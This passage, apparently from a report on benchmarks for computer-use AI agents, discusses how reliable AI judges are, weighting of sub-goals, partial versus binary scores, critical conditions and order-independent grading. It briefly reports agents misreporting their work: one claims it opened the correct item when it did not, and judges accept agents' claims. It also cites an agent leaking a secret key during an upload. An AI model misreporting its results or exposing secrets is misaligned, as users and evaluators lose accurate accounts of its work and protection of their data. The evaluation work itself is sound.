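Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In the labels annotators gave before seeing its verdict, raw agreement is about 79% in both cases, but kappa is 0.57 between two annotators and 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators' combined verdict. The verifier is probably the best of the three judges, but a kappa of 0.39 is the fairest estimate of how well it predicts what people decide on their own.

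### Why the published figures differ

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, and the team tested 12 judges against those labels. The most precise, a simple judge built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%. The benchmarks' own checkers had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the successful runs.

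The judges often failed because they accepted the agent's claims as true. A user asked one agent to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge passed the run. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

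As the table shows, these results are hard to compare with an error rate of 1.64% or an agreement rate of 85.7%. Some of the success rates are approximate.

| Source of the human labels | Runs | Successful runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davydova and colleagues | 1,280, desktop | 12% to 68%, by agent | 1.64% disagreement |
| He and colleagues | 300, web | about 59% | 85.3% agreement |
| Xue and colleagues | 1,800, web | 28% to 61%, by agent | 85.7% agreement |
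| Rosset and colleagues, internal | 140, web | about 58% | 1% false-positive rate |
| Rosset and colleagues, Browserbase | 106, web | about 17% | 8% false-positive rate |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302, web | 27% | at most 69.8% precision |

The share of successful runs accounts for much of the difference. In AgentRewardBench, 27% of runs succeeded. At that rate, a judge with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall has a false-positive rate of about 13%. Lù and colleagues write that judges wrongly mark 30% of trajectories as successful, but the 30% is a share of the runs that the judge passed, not of all runs.

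The same effect appears within CUAVerifierBench. The precision of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o works out to about 70% on the internal set and 22% on the Browserbase set. Most of this drop would have occurred even if the judge's recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, because the Browserbase set has so few successes. The Universal Verifier's precision falls from about 99% to just over 60% between the same two sets.

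*CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 runs on OSWorld tasks, of which 139 succeeded and 133 failed. It excludes very easy tasks, tasks that no agent solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. A method that requires unanimous agreement across several models and prompts reached a precision of 89.8%. Its precision would probably be lower on runs from a weak agent, because most of those runs fail.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks. The best judge in AgentRewardBench had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks on a business platform, but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where agents must recognize things in pictures. OSUniverse gives its judge a description of the expected result, which probably helps explain its low disagreement rate. But written criteria don't guarantee accurate verdicts. Wei and colleagues also gave their judge a list of conditions, and it was less accurate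 than their programs.

The studies also define success differently. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately, while CUARewardBench and the Universal Verifier count harmful or unrequested side effects as failures. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labeled successful and considered 8 to be failures under their own rules. In one of the 8, the user asked for the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A judge can't closely match two groups of careful reviewers who disagree this much.

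The last difference is the model the judge uses. On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge reached a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, so the 70% limit applied only to the judges Lù and colleagues had tested. But WebJudge was too strict with o4-mini. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, it counted 33.3% of the Claude agent's tasks as completed, while people counted 55.1%. Evaluators who choose a judge by precision alone can therefore greatly understate what agents can do.

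### Adopting a judge

A benchmark designer who reuses a published judge needs to test it on the new benchmark, because its published accuracy was measured on a particular set of tasks, agents and labels. *OSWORLD 2.0* is a good model for much of this procedure.

First, the designer gives programs everything they can check and turns the rest into yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user writes, "Tell Dana I can't make Tuesday's meeting and suggest Thursday instead." A program can check that the agent sent exactly one e-mail to Dana. The judge then answers three questions about the text:

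- Does the e-mail say that the user can't attend on Tuesday?
- Does it suggest Thursday?
- Is it free of invented reasons or promises?

A judge can answer these questions more consistently than "Is this a good reply?" The third question depends on what the user would want, so the task's author should confirm with other people that an invented excuse should fail. The judge should see the sent e-mail itself, not the agent's description of it.

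Next, the designer collects results whose correct verdict is known. These should include correct replies in different styles and wrong ones that look nearly right, such as an e-mail that declines Thursday and suggests Tuesday. Obvious failures, such as empty replies, raise the agreement rate but are a weak test of the judge. OSWorld 2.0 tests each judge prompt on correct results and on incorrect ones that are easy to confuse with them, and accepts the prompt only if the supported judge models are consistently accurate.

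At least two people should label these results without seeing the judge's verdict, and the benchmark should publish all four counts (true and false positives and negatives) so that readers can calculate precision, recall and kappa. The sample also has to be large enough, because even if a judge passes none of 60 independent near misses, its true false-positive rate on such cases could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Real runs by weak and strong agents should form a separate sample, because designers are unlikely to think of every mistake agents make.

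In a broader test, OSWorld 2.0 compared four judge models with human labels on three states from each of 20 tasks. The judges matched the human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of the individual sub-goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and judgments of text were generally more reliable than judgments of images.

The designer should then limit how much of the score depends on the judge. OSWorld 2.0 limits judges to half of the points in any one task, and they account for 11.53% of all points. These limits work well for partial credit, but they protect the full-completion rate less, because a single wrong rejection can fail an otherwise correct task. If points are spread evenly, an average task has about three sub-goals that depend on a judge. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 98.5% of the time has about a 4% chance of making at least one mistake across the three, and a judge that is right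 93.0% of the time has about a 20% chance.

Finally, the designer has to repeat the test whenever the judge model changes, even if the change wasn't the designer's choice. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) applies WebVoyager's judging procedure with GPT-4o because OpenAI had retired GPT-4V. Upgrading can also raise the false-negative rate, as happened with GPT-5.2. Davydova and colleagues warn that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't replace 2.0 Flash without changes to the prompts.

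If the evaluators have kept the old trajectories, they can regrade them with the new judge and review every verdict that changed. They should also publish the new scores for the old runs. Otherwise, a reader who compares this year's agent with last year's can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agent and how much from the judge.

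## Weighting sub-goals and giving partial credit

The agent that worked through the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim earned 76% of the available credit. Pass-or-fail grading would have given it zero, the same score as an agent that never opened the inbox. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore calls pass-or-fail grading too coarse for long tasks. The problem mattered less in the original OSWorld, whose short tasks leave little room for partial progress.

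### From sub-goals to a score

Suppose that task $i$ has several sub-goals, and that sub-goal $j$ has the weight $w_{ij}$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent achieved the sub-goal and 0 if it didn't. The partial score for the task is the weight of the achieved sub-goals divided by the total weight:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The benchmark's partial score is the average of $P_i$ over all tasks. Its binary score is the share of tasks with $P_i = 1$. If an agent misses one of 27 equally weighted sub-goals in a task, the partial score for that task is 96.3%, but the task adds nothing to the binary score.

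The gap between the partial score and the completion rate grows as tasks get longer. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of achieving each of a task's 27 sub-goals, its expected partial score is 95%, but it completes only 25% of its tasks. At 99% per sub-goal, it completes 76%. Real successes are far from independent, since an agent that understands a task tends to get most of it right. The best agent in June 2026 had a partial score of about 55% and completed about one in five tasks, whereas with independent successes it would have completed fewer than one in ten million.

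Some benchmarks also give whole tasks different weights. If $W_i$ is the weight of task $i$, the overall score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, P_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Both practices produce a "weighted score", but they calculate it very differently. OSUniverse gives harder tasks a larger $W_i$ but gives no partial credit. $P_i$ is always 0 or 1, so an agent that completes nine tenths of a Gold task scores 0 on it. OSWorld 2.0 weights all tasks equally and gives partial credit within each.

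### Harder tasks count for more in OSUniverse

Davydova and colleagues give each level twice the weight of the one before. The table shows how this affects the score for the best run of their strongest agent, OpenAI's Computer Use Agent. The numbers of passes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Level | Tests | Weight | Points available | Tests passed | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
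| Paper | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Wood | 58 | 1 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Bronze | 48 | 2 | 96 | 36 | 72 |
| Silver | 32 | 4 | 128 | 11 | 44 |
| Gold | 11 | 8 | 88 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 160 | | 375.5 | 109 | 179.5 |

The agent passed 68.1% of the tests but earned 47.8% of the points. Gold tests make up 7% of the tests but carry 23% of the points, and the agent passed one of them.

Doubling is a reasonable choice, but so are several others. Averaging the five levels' pass rates gives the same run 60.9%. Weighting each test by its step limit, as a rough measure of the work involved, gives 54.4%. Davydova and colleagues say they calibrated the tests' difficulty so that the best agents of the time would score at most 50%. With equal weights, this agent would have scored well above that limit, so whether the claim holds depends on the weights as much as on the tests.

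The weights affect the ranking much less. All eight agents in the study finish in the same order whether one counts tests or points. The weights mainly change how far apart the agents look and how much room for improvement seems to remain.

They also make the score noisier. One Gold test is worth 8 of 375.5 points, or 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if every test counted equally. This is almost as much as the standard deviation of 2.4 points across three runs of OpenAI's agent, which scored 47.8%, 45.1% and 43.1%. The agent passed one Gold test in the first run and none in the others.

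That test accounts for most of the drop from the first run to the second. The rest apparently comes from two Wood tests. The published Wood rate for the second run, 86.76%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tests, but 82.76% does, and it reproduces the published total. If 82.76% is the correct rate, the agent passed 109 tests in the first run and 106 in the second, a drop of 1.9 points unweighted and 2.7 points weighted.

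By the standard formula for weighted samples, OSUniverse's 160 tests are about as informative as 96 equally weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} = \frac{375.5^2}{1468.75} \approx 96$$

This is only approximate, because it assumes that results vary equally at every level. A designer who wants hard tasks to dominate the score can avoid the loss by writing more hard tasks, although these take the most work to write.

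### Binary and partial scores in OSWorld 2.0

For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab treats the binary score as the main result and reports the partial score beside it. These are some of its June 2026 results, with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means the agent could issue several actions before receiving the next screenshot. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Binary | Partial | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
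|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, one action at a time | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 completed over half as many tasks again as GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only about a tenth higher. It would be easy to conclude that the two models are nearly equal and that the binary score exaggerates a small difference. The last column suggests another explanation. If $B$ is the binary score, $P$ the partial score and $u$ the average credit on unfinished tasks, then

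$$P = B + (1 - B)\,u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{P - B}{1 - B}$$

Opus 4.8's advantage over GPT-5.5 comes mostly from finishing more tasks. On the tasks they didn't finish, the two models earned almost the same credit, 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5. Each extra finished task adds only the 58% of its credit that GPT-5.5 would typically have missed, so Opus 4.8's 7.6-point lead in completion accounts for about 4.4 points of its lead in partial credit. The other 0.9 points come from slightly better work on unfinished tasks. XLANG Lab reached a similar conclusion about Opus and GPT-5.5, and described the completion threshold as the hard "last mile". The completion lead is only about eight tasks, though, so another pair of runs could change it noticeably.

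The two scores can move in opposite directions. Letting Opus 4.7 batch its actions raised its binary score by 4.3 points but lowered its partial score by 0.2 points. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by benchmark partner Snorkel AI, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's thinking effort from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its binary score from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

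The leaderboard also has results for smaller step limits. When Opus 4.7 worked one action at a time, raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but it completed only one more task. A developer who looked only at the partial score would think the extra steps had been very useful, even though a customer who needed finished work would hardly notice them.

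### The newest results

Scores have risen quickly since June, but many of the published figures are partial scores, and some reports don't make this clear. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) reported that Simular's agent, Sai, had a 73% "success rate", and took this to mean that an agent could handle roughly three quarters of the defined tasks without human intervention. But Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, lists the 73% as a partial score and gives Sai's binary score as 28.25%. At that rate, Sai leaves about seven in ten tasks unfinished, so a person would still need to check every task unless the agent can tell which ones it finished.

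The article compared Sai's partial score with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 62.57%. OpenAI didn't publish a binary score, but Sol completed 27.34% of tasks in a separate run by Snorkel AI. Sai therefore led by about 10 points in partial credit and about one point in finished tasks, although different teams ran the two agents.

The most recent figures are partial scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a later release of the benchmark. They come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released in November 2026.

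| Agent | Release | Binary | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline set | not given | 87.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline set | not given | 83.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline set | not given | 81.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline set | not given | 79.5% | Anthropic |
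| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, best entry | 2.0 | 44.33% | 77.67% | *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2.0 | 39.25% | 69.56% | *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard |
| Sai | 2.0 | 28.25% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 27.34% | 62.72% | *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard |

Fable 5.1 was scored on both releases of the benchmark, and its partial score is 5.6 points higher on the newer one. Comparing its 77.9% on the older release with Fable 5.2's 89.3% on the newer one would show an improvement of 11.4 points, but about half of that comes from the change of benchmark.

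Published scores for Claude Opus 5 differ by more than nine points, which is more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaderboard has two entries for it at maximum effort, with partial scores of 77.67% and 68.31% and no explanation of the difference. Steel.dev lists 70.6% from Anthropic and 70.2% from an OpenAI table, and Tabbit lists 75.4% from a later Anthropic table. The runs differ in release, subset and grading.

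The number of tasks may differ as well. The leaderboard's binary scores for Opus 5, 44.33% and 31.43%, do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 108. They would match 43 of 97 and 33 of 105, so some tasks may have no result.

A partial score alone can't distinguish an agent that reliably finishes most tasks from one that makes a small mistake in more than half of them. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. If it averaged 62% on the tasks it didn't finish, as Fable 5.1 did on the August release, it fully completed about 72% of all tasks. If it averaged 80% on them, it fully completed only about 47%.

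### Choosing weights within a task

The choice of weights matters more in a long task, because there are more ways to divide the credit. XLANG Lab has two annotators check that each task's sub-goals cover the main workflow with "balanced weights". This could mean that the weights are equal, or that they are proportional to each sub-goal's effort or its importance to the user.

The table below lists invented sub-goals for a simple expense claim. The effort column gives the minutes a person might need for each one, and the importance column divides 100 points among them.

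| Sub-goal | Equal shares | Effort | Importance | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draft claim exists | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Employee number and cost center are right | 1 | 5 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Registration is entered correctly | 1 | 8 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Flights are entered correctly | 1 | 15 | 15 | yes | no |
| Hotel is entered correctly | 1 | 10 | 15 | yes | yes |
| All receipts are attached | 1 | 15 | 10 | yes | no |
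| The change from the new e-mail is included | 1 | 4 | 20 | no | yes |
| The claim is submitted | 1 | 1 | 20 | no | yes |
| **Score for A** | **75%** | **92%** | **60%** | | |
| **Score for B** | **75%** | **50%** | **75%** | | |

The agents tie with equal shares, A is far ahead by effort, and B is ahead by importance.

Equal shares give more weight to the parts of a task that the author divides more finely. If the hotel had separate sub-goals for its code, date, amount and receipt, it would count four times as much as the flights. This happens easily because some parts are simpler to check item by item. An author who uses equal shares should give each part of the task a fixed amount of credit and divide it among that part's checks.

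Effort is easier to measure than importance, since an evaluator can time a few people doing each sub-goal. It also corresponds to the labor an agent saves, if someone can use the unfinished result. But weighting by effort gives little credit for clicking "Submit", which takes a second, even though the user gets no money without it.

Weighting by importance is closest to what the user cares about, but it is the most subjective of the three and can go wrong. The invented weights, for example, favor agent B, which submitted a claim without the flights or the full set of receipts. Many users would prefer A's draft, because they could correct one figure and submit it themselves. A weighted sum gives each sub-goal a fixed value regardless of the others, but submitting a claim is valuable only if the claim is right. The task author can handle this by making credit for submission depend on correct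 amounts.

For most tasks, equal shares within budgeted parts are probably good enough. Where some sub-goals clearly matter more than others, two people who know the work can independently divide 100 points among them, then discuss any large differences. They should do this before they see how models perform, so that they aren't tempted to reward what a favorite model does well. Afterwards, the evaluator can recalculate the scores with equal shares. If two agents change places, the benchmark doesn't support a firm ranking of them.

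### Credit for the easy parts

Almost every agent can open the expense system and start a draft. Suppose these steps earn a third of the credit, and two agents earn 30% and 45% of the remaining credit. Their total scores are then 53% and 63%. The better agent did 50% more of the difficult work, but its score is less than 20% higher.

A similar pattern may be present in OSWorld 2.0, where the strong agents of June 2026 all had partial scores between about 41% and 55%. GPT-5.5 reached 49.5% with about 37,000 output tokens per task (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Opus 4.8 used six times as many and scored about five points higher. However, the benchmark's reviewers check that sub-goals represent meaningful progress instead of "shallow intermediate states". Not every agent gets the easy credit, either, since MiniMax M3 scored zero on 45% of the tasks.

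An agent can also get credit for things that were true before it started. The commission checker from the OpenComputer example requires that all 20 original sales records still be there. That condition is sensible, but scoring it as a separate sub-goal would reward an agent for doing nothing. If 5 of a task's 27 equally weighted sub-goals only require that something stay unchanged, an idle agent scores 18.5%.

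The author can correct for this by calculating the score of the untouched starting state, $P_0$, and rescaling:

$$P' = \frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}$$

With $P_0 = 18.5\%$, a raw score of 60% becomes 51%. An agent that damages the starting state can score below zero, which is informative but awkward to average. A simpler solution is to attach each such condition to the related sub-goal, so that an agent earns credit for the new commission columns only if the original records are intact.

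Steps that nearly every agent completes can stay in the record with a weight of zero. They don't affect the score, but they help a developer see where a weak agent got stuck. *OSWorld-Pro* uses sub-goals for diagnosis much more extensively, with over 2,800 for about 300 tasks. They show, for example, whether an agent had trouble with the keyboard or with clicking in the right place.

### When one mistake should cancel all credit

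Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The agent enters the right amount, date, reference number and account to debit, but sends the money to the wrong person. If the grader weights these five sub-goals equally, the agent scores 80%, even though the user has lost the money and still owes the plumber.

The task needs a critical condition, which multiplies the score instead of adding to it:

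$$P_i = c_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 0 if the agent violated any critical condition and 1 otherwise. An agent that prepares the payment correctly but stops before sending it keeps its partial credit because it hasn't paid anyone, while an agent that pays the wrong person scores 0.

Graders can treat a condition as critical if the user would rather the agent had done nothing than violated it. Paying a stranger, publishing a password and deleting the only copy of a file all meet this test. A missing receipt or incorrect account code on an expense claim usually doesn't, since the accounts office will send the claim back. The seriousness of an error can also depend on the task. A wrong date is a nuisance in a draft but may be serious on a submitted visa application.

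*OSWORLD 2.0* describes two harder cases. In one, an agent uploads a project to the code-hosting service GitLab but also exposes a secret key stored in one of the files. The user can cancel the key, but only after finding out about the leak, and somebody may have used it by then. The agent should get no credit, even though the instruction never mentions the key. In the other, an agent notices that the machine has only about 398 MB free and still downloads 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, which fills the disk. That was careless, but if the mix is finished and nothing was lost, the user can delete the downloads, so a deduction seems more appropriate than a zero.

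OSWorld 2.0 runs eight diagnostic checks for harm and puts the results in a safety report that doesn't affect the completion score. This lets readers decide how much each kind of harm matters. But an agent can leak a key and still count as having completed the task, and most people who quote the score won't look at the safety report.

Even a score of zero is too lenient for the misdirected payment, because an agent that does nothing also gets zero. Negative points would distinguish the two, but enough ordinary successes could then offset a misdirected payment. It's better to cancel the credit and also report how many runs violated a critical condition.

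Critical conditions need more reliable checks than ordinary sub-goals. If a check wrongly reports a failure in 2% of otherwise perfect runs, it lowers their average score by 0.07 points when it is one of 27 equal sub-goals, but by 2 points when it is a critical condition. If every sub-goal were critical, the partial score would be the same as the binary score, so an author should reserve critical conditions for the few errors that leave the user worse off.

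### What to report

Evaluators disagree on whether to lead with the binary or partial score. Epoch AI charts the binary score for OSWorld 2.0 and keeps the partial score in its data file. Steel.dev ranks agents by the partial score because it distinguishes them better when few agents complete many tasks. That was a good argument in June, when several models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks. The argument weakens as partial scores approach 100% and the differences between leading models shrink to a few points.

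The binary score should come first when the question is how much work an agent can take over, and it should always have the partial score next to it. Two more figures cost nothing to add, the average credit on unfinished tasks and the share of tasks with no credit at all. They reveal differences that the main scores hide:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary score | 13.0% | 13.9% |
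| Partial score | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Average credit on unfinished tasks | 42% | 41% |
| Tasks with no credit | 19% | 31% |
| Average credit on the other tasks | about 61% | about 71% |

The two agents' results are almost identical in the first three rows. But GPT-5.5 earned credit on more tasks, while Opus 4.7 earned more credit on average for the tasks where it earned any, so a developer would try to improve them in different ways. Neither pattern explains why the runs failed, and Qian (2026) argues in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that no single success rate can. In the genuine failures Qian examined, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than trouble carrying out actions on the screen.

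A benchmark that weights whole tasks should publish its unweighted pass rate and, as OSUniverse does, its results for each level. It should also report the average of several runs instead of the best one. For OpenAI's agent, the average is 45.3% and the best run is 47.8%.

Each score should also be reported with the benchmark's release, the subset and number of tasks, the step limit, and the judge model. The weights should be public, along with the result of every sub-goal in every run, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the score. These results take up very little space compared with the screenshots.

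## Scoring tasks that can be done in more than one order

OSWorld 2.0's partial score counts the sub-goals an agent achieved, regardless of order. Some other benchmarks track the agent's progress through a task and check whether it achieves sub-goals in a certain order. This can reveal more about an unfinished run, but it can also penalize an agent that did everything right in an order the task's designer hadn't thought of.

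### Fifteen ways to file a claim

A simplified expense claim has six sub-goals. The agent finds the total on the receipt (G1) and the staff number in an earlier report (G2), converts the total to the claim's currency (G3), fills in the form (G4), attaches the receipts (G5) and submits the claim (G6). The diagram is a dependency graph, where an arrow from one sub-goal to another means that the agent has to complete the first before the second. The weights in parentheses add up to 10.

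```
G1 total (1) ──► G3 convert (2) ──┐
                                  ├─► G4 form (3) ──┐
G2 staff number (1) ──────────────┘                 ├─► G6 submit (2)
G5 receipts (1) ────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Submission always comes last. G2 can come before, between or after G1 and G3, so the sub-goals that lead up to the form have three possible orders. The agent can attach the receipts at any of five points in each order, which gives 15 valid orders.

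A fixed list from G1 to G6 accepts only one of these orders. Suppose an agent attaches the receipts first, does everything else in the listed order and files a perfect claim. If the grader compares the run with the list position by position, only the submission is in its expected place, and the agent earns 2 of 10 points. If the grader looks for each item after the previous one in the run and stops at the first it can't find, the agent earns 7. A lenient grader that withholds points only for the item out of place would give 9.

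A list of actions is stricter than a list of sub-goals, because it also rejects an agent that uses a keyboard shortcut instead of a menu. *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) objects to such lists because they assume a single solution, the same objection that OSWorld raised to recorded runs. Checking only the result doesn't fully remove the problem, because a checker's author may have had one route in mind when deciding what the result should look like. XLANG Lab found that "different but correct paths" were a source of wrong verdicts in OSWorld, which inspects only the end state.

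### Checking every sub-goal at the end

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes the simplest remedy. Its graders compare the final state with all of a task's sub-goals at once to allow for different valid routes. For the expense claim, a program would read the amount, the staff number, the attachments and the claim's status after the agent stops, so all 15 orders would get the same score.

This should be the default, but it works only for sub-goals that leave a record. An agent that reads the right total and then crashes before it opens the form has achieved G1, yet nothing in the expense system shows this. The task author can accept that the agent loses credit for G1, or move the weight of G1 through G3 onto the form's fields, where a program can check the results.

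A program that ignores the order still has to check everything the user asked for. In an example from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the user wants the shortest walking route on a map. A program that checks only the places along the route would accept a driving route.

### A check at each node

Xu and colleagues introduced graph-based grading to computer-use benchmarks to record progress during a run without requiring steps to be done in a single order. Their benchmark, CRAB, has 120 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, an Android phone or both. Each task has a dependency graph in which each node $v$ has a small program $b_v(s)$ that returns 1 if the machine's current state $s$ meets a condition and 0 otherwise.

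A node with no prerequisites is active from the start. Any other node becomes active once the evaluator has verified all its prerequisites. After every action, the evaluator tests the active nodes, and each success may activate others. In the expense claim, G1, G2 and G5 are active from the start. G3 becomes active once G1 is verified, and G4 once both G2 and G3 are verified. An agent that attaches the receipts first gets credit for them immediately.

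The nodes test states rather than actions. If a task involves editing a file, the program checks that the file has changed and that the agent saved it, so the agent can use either a text editor or the command line.

The arrows come from what each part of a task uses and produces. If one part downloads a file and another edits it, the download has to come first. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 templates for such parts and combined them to generate 104 of the tasks, and a person revised the instructions. Inputs and outputs are also a good guide for drawing a graph by hand. An author who can't name what one sub-goal supplies to the next should leave out the arrow.

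The resulting partial score, the completion ratio, weights every node equally. In 2024 results using GPT-4o, a single agent and a team of agents each completed 14.17% of the tasks, but the single agent had a completion ratio of 38.01% and the team 33.34%. Human testers completed 75.00% of the tasks and had a completion ratio of 85.10%.

A mistake in a graph can lose the agent many points because the evaluator tests a node only after its prerequisites pass. Suppose the program for G1 checks for the receipt on the screen, but the agent takes the correct total from the bank record. G1 never passes, so the evaluator never tests G3, G4 or G6. A perfect claim earns only the 2 points for G2 and G5, as it might under the strictest fixed list. The graph's author can prevent this by crediting a prerequisite whenever a later result proves that the agent must have met it. Here, the right converted amount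 in the form would be enough to credit G1, since it hardly matters where the agent found the total.

Testing during the run can also give credit for work that is later undone. An agent might attach the receipts, earn the point and then accidentally remove them while editing the form. The evaluator should therefore retest any condition that is meant to last at the end of the run, and keep credit from the middle of the run only for things that are supposed to disappear, such as a temporary file.

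### States that every valid route passes through

A grader can also do without arrows if it knows which states are unavoidable. Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, call these "essential states". Their benchmark, Android Agent Arena, has 201 tasks in 20 popular phone apps. In one example, the user wants to search Booking.com for a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on February 20 for two adults. The list of essential states is:

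- the app is open;
- the agent has selected a one-way flight;
- the departure city is Beijing;
- the arrival city is Shanghai;
- the date is February 20;
- the number of adults is two;
- the search results are on the screen.

The agent can choose the number of adults before or after the cities. A language model checks a few consecutive screens at a time, along with the text and buttons the app reports for them, and identifies which essential states the agent has reached. It does this across the whole run, and the software combines the results. The agent passes if it reached every essential state at some point in the run. If it didn't, the share it reached shows how far it got. An agent called UI-TARS completed none of the hard tasks but reached 41.8% of their essential states.

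Chai and colleagues adopted this method partly because their programs had been too strict. A program might fail an agent that opened a wrong page and then found its way back, or one whose final screen had a pop-up covering the important part. The language model passed UI-TARS on 21.9% of tasks, compared with 16.9% for the programs. The paper's figures don't support its claim that the model's verdicts are closer to human judgment. Both methods agreed with people on 93.0% of UI-TARS's tasks. Across six agents, the programs agreed with people more often by a fraction of a percentage point, so the model apparently introduced about as many errors as it removed.

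The collecting step may cause false positives. Suppose the agent selects two adults, then changes the date, and the app resets the number of adults to one. The grader has already recorded "two adults", so the list is complete even though the final search is for one person. The grader needs to check that the agent's selections were all in place when the results appeared.

An author also has to be sure that every state on the list is essential, because a list can describe the usual route accurately and still exclude another one. This also applies to lists that GPT-4o writes, even though people judged all 30 of them in a test to be correct. For each state, it helps to ask whether a person could get the same result without it.

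### Judged sub-goals in sequence

*OSWorld-Pro*, a September 2026 paper from NVIDIA, goes back to a fixed order, but of sub-goals instead of actions. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 sub-goals, or about nine per task. The tasks involve more applications each than OSWorld's, and some run on less common versions of Linux.

A language model split each task into sub-goals, and people corrected the lists. They also ordered the sub-goals so that each depended on the one before, or skipped the task if they couldn't. Annotators then labeled every step of existing agent runs by sub-goal, feasibility, progress and completion. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

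The labels were used to test GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, which then graded new runs by 14 models. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every sub-goal that people had considered feasible.

| Model | Tasks with all feasible sub-goals completed | Feasible sub-goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
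| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

The abstract compares Opus 5's 75.7% on the new benchmark with 83.4% on OSWorld and concludes that the new benchmark is challenging even for the best models. For weaker models, there is good evidence that scores are lower because the tasks are harder. MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on the new benchmark. Changing the scoring order would not fix this, because only 39% of its clicks advanced a sub-goal and it often missed the button it was trying to press.

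The 7.7-point gap for Opus 5 is much harder to interpret. The 83.4% may not be Opus 5's score, because *OSWorld-Pro* elsewhere attributes it to "the top Opus model", and *OSWORLD 2.0* gives almost the same figure, 83.5%, for Opus 4.8. If the score belongs to Opus 4.8, that model's gap is 5.7 points, which could just about be chance with samples of this size.

Errors by the judge could also account for the gap. The judge agreed with people on 94.1% of sub-goals, but a task counts only if the judge accepts all of them. Suppose an agent truly completes 83.4% of tasks, each with 9.2 sub-goals, and the judge wrongly rejects just 1% of completed sub-goals, independently of one another:

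$$0.834 \times 0.99^{9.2} \approx 0.76$$

That alone would lower the score to about 76%. The judge also wrongly accepts some sub-goals, which raises the score, and the published agreement rate doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

In one task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet, a written report and a slide presentation. The slides need a chart from the spreadsheet but nothing from the report, so a person could sensibly make them before the report. However, the task's list puts the report's four sub-goals before the slides. The judge is told to assign each step either to the same sub-goal as the previous step or to the next one on the list. Under this rule, an agent can't go straight from the spreadsheet to the slides, or earn credit for returning to the spreadsheet to fix a formula it missed.

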